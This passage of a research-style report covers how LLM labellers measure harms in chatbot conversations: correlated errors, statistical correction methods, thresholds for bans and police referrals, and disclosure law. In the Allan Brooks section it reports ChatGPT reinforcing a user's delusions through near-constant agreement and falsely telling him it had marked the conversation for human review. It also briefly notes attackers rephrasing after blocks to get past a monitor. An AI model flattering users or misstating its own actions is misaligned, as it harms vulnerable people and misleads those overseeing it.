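| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
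| The same three models (Hossain and colleagues) | Better of two answers, safety data | 0.60 | 1.4 |

The effective number measures how much the labellers' errors average out. It does not mean that two independent models could replace Kohli's nine, and it does not predict how accurate a vote will be. Voting also brought little or no improvement in accuracy. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On the safety data, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

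Some of the shared mistakes in Kohli's study may be defensible readings of ambiguous items, since the reference label was the majority choice of 100 people and a third of the items came from those that had divided people most. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the shared mistakes, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models had different developers and designs. Gorbett and colleagues tested classifiers that read models' internal activations. For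 one type of classifier, pairs from different model families jointly accepted 8.9% of false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. For another type, pairs from different families jointly accepted slightly more than pairs from the same family.

Combining strong and weak models produced more varied errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the ordinary comparisons, while the three leading models in the table reached 93.3% on their own.

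These correlations come from tasks where models were wrong 8–40% of the time, so they may not apply to a labeller that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. A provider would have to measure the correlation on its own traffic, which requires reference labels.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

Dawid and Skene proposed a way around this requirement in 1979. Their method estimates every labeller's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out a version for language models. For yes-or-no labels, the steps are:

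1. Give each conversation a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the provisional labels as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each labeller's sensitivity and false positive rate.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each conversation is a true case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities as labels, until the results stop changing.

Suppose A and B flag a conversation and C does not. Step 3 compares two products:

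- if it is a true case: P × s_A × s_B × (1 − s_C)
- if it is not: (1 − P) × f_A × f_B × (1 − f_C)

The probability of a true case is the first product divided by the sum of the two products. This method can outperform a majority vote because it gives more weight to labellers that seem reliable. But multiplying the rates is correct only if the labellers' errors are independent, meaning that once the truth about a conversation is known, one labeller's answer doesn't help predict another's.

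The next example breaks that assumption. A and B both mistake dark jokes for suicidal thoughts, while C makes no mistakes at all.

| Labels | Conversations | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| All three flag | 20 | Suicidal thoughts |
| A and B flag, C does not | 30 | Dark jokes |
| Nobody flags | 950 | Neither |

The majority vote labels 50 conversations as cases. Judged by those labels, A and B are perfect and C has a sensitivity of 40%. Because A and B appear never to make false positives, step 3 then confirms all 50 as certain cases. The calculation stops there, giving a prevalence of 5% when the truth is 2% and ranking the only perfect labeller last. The error can't be detected from the data, because the wrong answer fits all three counts exactly. A larger sample with the same pattern would give the same result.

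In Kohli's tests, the method was less accurate than a majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another (89.5% against 88.7%). According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), without the independence assumption, the labels from a panel of language models determine only a range of possible error rates rather than a single set.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that doesn't require reference labels or independent labellers. Each labeller judges a statement and its opposite, such as "this user shows signs of suicidal thoughts" and "this user shows no such signs". If two labellers both accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. Counting these shared contradictions gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. In tests on three datasets, this minimum was 30–78% of the number of shared errors in models' direct answers,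 after the researchers removed the models' bias towards answering yes. The check would miss the mistake about dark jokes if A and B each accepted the wrong statement and rejected its opposite.

### Two labellers and two populations

The Dawid–Skene method needs more information than the agreement between two labellers provides. Two yes-or-no labellers produce four counts (both flag, only the first, only the second, neither). Because the counts add up to a known total, only three are independent, but the method has to estimate five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates per labeller. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models and used 400 human labels to supply the missing information.

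Hui and Walter's solution, from 1980, was to use a second population. Two populations supply six numbers. If the labellers' error rates are the same in both, there are also six unknowns, because the second population adds only its own prevalence. In each population, the share of conversations that both labellers flag is

s₁ × s₂ × P + f₁ × f₂ × (1 − P),

and similar equations cover the other counts. Veterinary researchers often use the method because many animal diseases lack a perfect test. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists its three assumptions: the populations differ in prevalence, the tests work equally well in both, and their errors are independent.

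A chatbot provider could use its consumer and business logs as the two populations. The second assumption would be doubtful, since error rates vary with the language and style of conversations. The third would fail in the same way as before. Suppose each labeller flags 80% of suicidal conversations, 80% of dark jokes and nothing else, and the labellers' flags are independent within each group. The consumer log contains 1% of each. The business log contains 0.1% suicidal conversations and 0.4% jokes. The method would estimate a false positive rate of zero and a prevalence of 2% in the consumer log and 0.5% in the business log, which are two and five times the true figures.

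*Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did not assume that two antibody tests were independent, because both measure the same biological process. The same concern applies to two language models trained on similar text. Researchers can add terms for dependence if they have data from enough populations. In *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, two COVID-19 tests and three groups of people gave nine numbers for estimating seven unknowns, which left room for two such terms.

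Rare categories also require very large samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that 50,000 samples would determine a specificity of 99.9% only to within about 0.4 percentage points, four times the 0.1% false positive rate. A provider could easily reduce this uncertainty by labelling millions of conversations automatically, but that would not reduce the bias from mistakes the labellers share.

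### Limiting how bad a labeller may be

A provider that has some human labels can combine them with a model's labels in a single calculation. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start with a small set of items labelled by both a person and a model, and a much larger set labelled only by the model. They find the prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate that make all the observed labels most probable. They add limits that keep the sensitivity and false positive rate within plausible ranges, so that a small human sample cannot produce absurd values.

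The limits come from the human-labelled items. By default, each is a 75% interval, which narrows with more human labels. A variant groups items by the model's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers. The basic version reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. The grouped version reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The typical error fell by up to about 5% and 16% respectively, a modest improvement on the earlier corrections.

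Very wide limits on the error rates have almost no effect, while limits that exclude the true rates cause a bias that more data cannot remove. As with borrowed error rates, the false positive rate matters most when a harm is rare. Suppose a provider caps labeller B's false positive rate at 0.8%, perhaps because of results on public data, when it is really 1%. The method then counts the extra flags as true cases. With 2,000 human-labelled conversations and ten million others, Shen and colleagues' formula would give an estimate of about 0.32% instead of 0.1%.

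### Estimating missed cases from an overlap

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch and mark some, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, can be applied to two labellers:

estimated cases = flags from the first × flags from the second / flags they share.

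The figures Zeng and colleagues report for the word list and the moderation classifier are enough to make this calculation, although they did not make it themselves. The word list flagged 31,755 of about 1.5 million messages, the classifier flagged about 54,700, and 12,258 messages appeared in both sets. The formula gives about 141,700 cases, or 9.5% of messages. At least one labeller flagged 4.96% of messages, so by this estimate both would have missed almost half of all cases.

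That estimate is untrustworthy because it rises to 10.8% if only the classifier's harassment and hate categories count, even though a narrower category cannot contain more cases than a broader one.

False positives are one cause. The formula treats every flag as a true case, but most of these flags were wrong. Using only the estimated number of confirmed cases in each set gives:

| | All flags | Confirmed cases |
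|---|---|---|
| Word list | 31,755 | 12,397 |
| Harassment and hate categories | 16,484 | 2,207 |
| Both | 3,240 | 1,134 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 161,600 | 24,100 |
| Share of messages | 10.8% | 1.6% |

The corrected 1.6% is still unreliable because the two labellers are better at catching different things. Suppose there are 1,000 jailbreaks and 1,000 insults. A word list catches 80% of the jailbreaks and 20% of the insults, while a classifier catches 10% of the jailbreaks and 80% of the insults. Neither produces false positives. They flag 1,000 and 900 messages, with 240 in common, so the formula gives 3,750 cases when there are 2,000. The overlap is small because the labellers specialise, and this inflates the formula's estimate of how many cases both missed.

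The estimate can also be too low. If both labellers find crude insults easily and miss sarcastic ones, their flags overlap heavily, which lowers the estimate. Zeng and colleagues checked 29 unflagged messages and found four hostile ones, which suggests that both labellers miss some kinds of hostility. Without a larger random sample of unflagged messages, nobody can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

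### Sending disputed conversations to people

Disagreement can also show where human review would be most useful. In Kohli's study, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. On the other 681, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Reviewing only the disputed items would have covered about 90% of the majority's errors, but reviewers would still have had to read 68% of the items.

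How much reviewers have to read depends on how clear the categories are. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models identify the main argument in 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food aid. When the models chose their own labels, all four agreed on 1.4% of comments. With a fixed list of 17 categories, they agreed on 29.9%, so about 70% would still have gone to a reviewer. By contrast, the leading models in Cisco's study disagreed on only one or two conversations per 1,000 when given a detailed definition of harassment.

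Najera and colleagues object to settling disagreements between models by vote, because a comment can make several arguments at once. They propose keeping each model's label and letting a human reader decide. After seeing the models' labels for 40 comments, their own reader revised 21 labels, and nine of those revisions introduced an idea that no model had suggested in the first round.

Reviewing only the conversations on which labellers disagree misses the errors they share. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate classifier's errors. A provider can look for shared errors by also checking a random sample of the conversations on which its labellers agree. Suppose all the labellers leave 985,000 of a million conversations unflagged, and 0.1% of those are true cases. Checking 10,000 of them would find about ten true cases, enough to estimate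 that the labellers had missed roughly 500 to 1,800 in total.

Another option is to publish how strongly the labellers agreed. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three models sort 6,639 reports of AI security incidents and other AI harms into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope. They graded each result "agree" if all three models gave the same answer, "split" if two did, and "disagree" if all three differed.

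Such grades are useful only if agreement predicts accuracy. One reviewer, who was also an author, labelled 1,200 of the incidents before seeing the models' votes, and disagreed with the models' consensus on 75% of them. After seeing the votes, the reviewer still overruled the consensus on 553 incidents (46%). The 1,200 incidents came from all three grades, so the unanimous labels may have been more accurate. Precision also varied by category, from 13% for attacks on the databases that AI systems search to 93% for attacks that plant instructions in a model's input. A reader would therefore need to know the category as well as the grade to judge a label. Because there was only one reviewer, it is also unclear how many of the disputes reflect the models' errors and how many reflect vague categories.

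### Publishing a range

A provider could also report the lowest and highest prevalence that its labellers measure. The range shows how much the result depends on which of those labellers is used, and a wide range is a reason not to rely on any single figure. But it isn't a confidence interval, and the true prevalence may lie outside it. In Zeng and colleagues' data, the harassment and hate categories flagged 1.10% of messages and the word list flagged 2.12%, but the estimate after checking the flags was 0.90%, below both.

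The range of results across labellers doesn't account for mistakes they all share, sampling error, or cases in conversations that were never sampled. If every labeller uses the same definition, the range also doesn't show how much a different definition would change the result. One poor labeller can widen the range, and several similar models can make it misleadingly narrow.

Setting explicit limits on the error rates gives a more informative range. Labeller A from the earlier example measured a prevalence of 0.19%. Suppose the provider has good evidence that A's sensitivity is between 60% and 90% and its false positive rate is between 0.05% and 0.15%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a true prevalence between 0.04% and 0.23%. If these limits are right, the range must contain the true value, apart from sampling error, whether or not A makes the same mistakes as another labeller. If a second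 labeller with the same definition gives a range that does not overlap with A's, at least one of the limits must be wrong.

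## From flags and estimates to decisions

A flag can lead a provider to act against one account, so it matters how likely that user is to be a true case. A prevalence estimate can lead the provider to change a product or a legislature to write a rule, and those decisions depend on how common such cases are.

### When to act on one conversation

Suppose a conversation has a probability p of being a true case. A false alarm (acting on a harmless conversation) costs C_F, and a miss (failing to act on a true case) costs C_M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M, which rearranges to

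p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The costs in the next table are invented, but they show why one threshold can't serve every action.

| Action | What a false alarm does | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis message | Shows a user a helpline number they did not need | 99 times | 1% |
| Human review | Takes a few minutes and exposes a private conversation to a stranger | 19 times | 5% |
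| Ban | Takes away an account and the work stored in it | One ninth | 90% |

If the tenant's remark has a 3% chance of being a sign of suicidal thoughts, the provider should show a helpline number but not send the conversation to a reviewer. In the example of ten million conversations, 47% of labeller A's flags and 8% of labeller B's were correct. Under the same assumptions, a flag from either labeller would justify a crisis message or a review, but not a ban.

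Anthropic uses a low threshold of this kind on Claude.ai. Its suicide and self-harm classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, and a flag triggers a banner with sources of help.

The harm counted for a miss should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. If a banned user can open a new account the same day, a ban prevents less harm, and the threshold for banning should be higher.

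### From a flag to a reviewer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a flag can lead to a penalty. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match known files flag accounts or conversations. Trained reviewers then examine the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation, which assesses the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

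Human review does not guarantee that most bans are correct. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the true cases they read and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless conversations. They would confirm 8,100 true cases and about 5,000 harmless ones from labeller B's 108,900 flags, so 38% of the resulting bans would be wrong. They would confirm 8,100 true cases and 500 harmless ones from labeller A's 18,990 flags, so 6% of the bans would be wrong. This calculation assumes that reviewers do not share the labeller's mistakes; if they do, a larger share of bans would be wrong.

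Reviewers may also have time for only a fraction of the flags, so it matters which they read first. Claude's self-assessments include a priority score for this purpose. The threshold rule suggests setting such a score by multiplying the probability of a true case by the harm that a review could prevent. A 10% chance of child abuse should then come before a 90% chance of spam.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by customer organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety staff. Customers who do authorised security research can have their permitted targets added to the instruction. Claude then leaves work on those targets unflagged but still flags attacks on others.

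### Why several flags can mean more than one

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster, and a labeller flags 80% of fraudsters' conversations and 1% of everyone else's. After one flagged conversation, the chance that the account belongs to a fraudster is

0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.01),

or about 7%. If the next conversation is also flagged and the labeller's mistakes are independent, the 0.8 and the 0.01 are each squared, and the chance rises to 86%.

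But mistakes about the same person are seldom independent. A crime novelist may trigger the labeller every day. Suppose all the false positives come from the 2% of harmless users who write about crime, and the labeller flags half of their conversations. Its overall false positive rate is still 1%, but the chance of wrongly flagging two conversations in a row from a harmless user is 0.5%, instead of the 0.01% it would be if mistakes were independent. Two flags then raise the probability of fraud only to 11%. Repeated flags are much stronger evidence when they concern different subjects or come from labellers that make different mistakes.

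The amount of traffic also matters. At a false positive rate of 1%, a harmless business customer with 100,000 conversations a day would receive about 1,000 flags. A fixed limit of, say, 50 flags would send every large customer to the safety staff for review. Comparing each customer's flag count with the number of false flags expected for its traffic would work better.

A danger can also become clear only across several conversations. If the tenant asks a week later who could take a cat, the question looks ordinary without the earlier remark. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduces "safety summaries", short model-written notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of risks spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to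 others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors. An incorrect summary could influence responses in every later conversation, and any flags that followed would not be independent evidence.

### What appeals reveal

Appeals provide some evidence about wrongful bans, but few precise numbers. OpenAI's account of its review process mentions appeals without giving figures. Anthropic reported 11.4 million bans and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026, a reversal rate of 0.37%. But only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If the users who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong.

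The true number is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It could also be far above 42,000, since some wrongly banned users will open an account elsewhere instead of appealing. A provider could narrow the range by asking reviewers to re-examine a random sample of bans without telling them the original decision or whether the user had appealed.

### A million words with ChatGPT

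Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT led Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. His transcripts are more than a million words long. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed them with Brooks's permission.

Adler ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. The classifiers look for ways a chatbot may reinforce a user's beliefs. In a sample of 200 messages, they found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages and affirmation of the user's uniqueness in more than 90%, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

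As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, these flags did not exist during the conversation. Adler produced them months later, and Futurism notes that OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers on its own traffic. The case therefore shows that suitable classifiers were available, but not that OpenAI ignored their flags. To set an alarm threshold, OpenAI would also need to know how often the classifiers flag harmless conversations, because an agreeable chatbot could trigger them while helping with a recipe.

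*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a human report that did reach OpenAI. Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report the conversation. ChatGPT falsely replied that it had triggered an internal flag and that the conversation was "marked for human review". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can neither start a human review nor see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm. The team answered with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him, and then with a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A third exchange also failed to address his report.

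A flag in this case would have concerned ChatGPT's behaviour, so banning the user would have made no sense. The useful responses were to suggest a break, change how the model replied, or have staff look more closely. These do little harm when a flag is wrong, so they would justify a fairly low threshold.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and injured 27 at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as The Standard reports. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

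OpenAI has confirmed the main events. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered banning the account and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI also told the Vancouver Sun that it had considered alerting the Canadian authorities (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

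The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report about a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence over several days. According to the report, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed going to the police. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

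The labeller had therefore flagged the conversations, and people disagreed about them. The threshold they had to apply was demanding, and sources word it differently. The Standard quotes it as a "credible or imminent" plan, while O'Leary writes "credible and imminent". Under O'Leary's stricter wording, a believable threat with no date would not qualify.

OpenAI later relaxed its referral criteria, because a user planning an attack may not mention its target, means or timing. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the account to the police under the new protocol. This single case, whose outcome was already known, does not show how many harmless users OpenAI would also refer. The ban also had limited effect, because the attacker had a second account that OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. OpenAI found it after the police released the attacker's name.

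British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. The province accuses OpenAI of failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No court has yet ruled on the claims, and Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. A broad duty would in effect lower the threshold for referrals, because it would add legal liability to the other consequences of missing a case.

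### How many false referrals are acceptable?

A hypothetical service has a billion users, ten of whom will attempt a mass attack this year. Its labeller and reviewers together identify nine of the ten, and they wrongly identify one in 100,000 of the others. The service would make about 10,000 referrals, nine of them correct.

By the threshold rule, referring all of them is justified if a missed attack is at least 1,100 times as bad as a needless referral. Many people would readily accept that ratio. But if the police could prevent only one attack in 20 after a warning, the ratio would have to be about 22,000. A needless referral can do serious harm, for example when armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis. Referrals may also discourage people from discussing violent thoughts with a chatbot, including those it might have persuaded to seek help.

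OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The number could reflect more threats, better detection or a lower threshold. To judge it, readers would need to know how many cases reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found credible. OpenAI plans regular reports from early 2027.

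OpenAI is also introducing milder responses. When recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will give less information that someone could misuse. The company is working on applying the same limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. A much lower probability of harm is enough to justify these limits than to justify a police referral.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two Claude users whom Anthropic reported to the police within six weeks in 2026. The first claimed on a Friday that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the police the following Tuesday. The man later said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. The second user threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office in Florida and wrote the next night that she had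 a new gun. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports.

Even if the threat was a joke, that does not make the first referral a mistake, because the reviewers had to decide based on what they could read at the time. The delay is harder to defend, because a threat serious enough to report to the police on Tuesday was probably already serious enough on Friday.

### Figures near a threshold

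Decisions about products and rules often depend on whether estimated prevalence is above a limit. Suppose a provider could add a pause screen to every conversation. The screen causes users 1 unit of inconvenience per conversation and prevents 800 units of harm in each true case. It is worth adding if prevalence is above 1/800, or 0.125%.

Labeller A flagged 0.19% of the ten million conversations, so the provider would add the screen. A labeller with the same sensitivity but a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag 0.10%, and the provider would reject the screen. The true prevalence was 0.1%, so the screen would have done slightly more harm than good.

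The same problem affects rules. If a regulator required an outside audit whenever measured prevalence exceeded 0.2%, labeller A's provider would narrowly avoid one. A rise in the labeller's false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12% would lift the measurement to 0.21% and trigger the audit, even if users' behaviour did not change. A provider could also avoid the audit by switching to a less sensitive labeller.

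A rule based on corrected estimates would be harder to manipulate, but it must specify which end of the interval to compare with the audit threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2% and a provider's true prevalence is 0.1%. If people checked 2,000 randomly chosen conversations, the interval would run from about zero to 0.24%. Triggering an audit only when the lower end exceeds 0.2% would protect providers that measure poorly, because small samples give wide intervals. If the rule used the upper end instead, this provider would have a reason to check more conversations, since checking about 15,000 would bring the upper end down to around 0.15%.

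### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires providers of intermediary services to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. Under Article 15, the report must include the purpose of any automated tools, indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, and any safeguards. Small companies are mostly exempt. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

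The act does not define the error rate, so for labeller B a provider could correctly report that 1% of all labels were wrong, that 10% of true cases were missed, or that 92% of flags were wrong. A provider can also comply without publishing any estimate of how common a harm is.

How the act applies to chatbots is uncertain. It covers search engines and services that transmit or store information supplied by their users, and it was not written for answers that a provider's own model generates. A web search feature or a public gallery of user-made chatbots fits these categories more easily than a private conversation does. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists reports under the act for 2024 and 2025, so the company evidently treats at least part of its business as covered.

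California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243 of 2025, applies to AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and some bots in video games. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may well include general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

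From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must describe the operator's procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and state how many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it does not require operators to report error rates or total traffic.

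A count of referrals could make a careful operator look worse than a careless one. Suppose two operators each have 1,000 conversations in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and each shows a helpline number whenever it detects such a conversation. The first detects 900 of them but also shows the number to 10,000 users who don't need it, so it reports 10,900 referrals. The second detects 400 and raises 100 false alarms, so it reports 500. Someone who used these counts to measure risk would prefer the second operator, even though it missed 600 of the conversations.

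US law also requires providers that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. That total is not a count of offenders, because OpenAI explained in an earlier edition of its figures that several reports can concern the same user or item and that the total includes supplementary reports.

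### What a published figure should state

Readers need a clear definition, such as the separate category for crises that McBain and colleagues recommend, and other details as well. The next table shows an invented report with enough detail for an outsider to check and reuse a figure.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The user expresses thoughts of ending their own life, including veiled remarks but excluding fiction |
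| Unit and period | Share of conversations in September |
| Exclusions | Business accounts, deleted conversations and users who opted out, together 20% of traffic |
| Labeller version | Version 4 of the prompt, on one named model for the whole month |
| Measured prevalence | 0.19% |
| Sensitivity | 91% (95% interval 78–96%) |
| False positive rate | 0.10% (0.07–0.13%) |
| Source of the error rates | 43,000 random conversations from the same month, with human reference labels |
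| Corrected prevalence | 0.10% (0.07–0.13%) |
| Changes since the last report | Version 4 replaced version 3, which would have measured 0.16% in September |

The last row prevents a false trend. If the August report gave a measured prevalence of 0.15% with version 3, readers would see a rise to 0.19% in September. Running both versions on September's conversations shows that 0.03 percentage points of the increase came from the new labeller and 0.01 from everything else. To make this comparison, the provider needs to keep the old version available for one extra month.

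### The case against full disclosure

Abusers can learn from detailed information about a labeller, so Anthropic keeps some settings of its monitoring systems secret. 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block replies as they happen would have reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from each block what to rephrase. A published list of the tactics a labeller misses would help them in a similar way.

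Another objection is privacy, because small counts for a rare harm in one language or region could identify individuals. Measuring error rates also requires people to read private conversations, and the invented report above used 43,000 of them, almost all harmless.

The work is also expensive. If two reviewers each read 43,000 conversations at three minutes per conversation, they would need 4,300 hours in total, more than two years of full-time work for one person. One sample can serve several categories, but a new language or product may need its own sample. A large provider can afford this more easily than a small company, so a uniform rule could favour the largest firms.

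These objections apply to some details much more than others. Definitions, units, exclusions and version dates take almost no effort to publish and give abusers little help. A category's average sensitivity does not show which phrasings escape detection. Thresholds, prompts and error rates for particular tactics are more dangerous to publish, but a provider could show them to an auditor in confidence.

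Providers may also fear that honest reporting will damage their reputation, since a provider that improves its detection will report more harm than a competitor that makes little effort to find it. Publishing sensitivity alongside prevalence would reduce that damage, because readers could see which provider had missed more cases.
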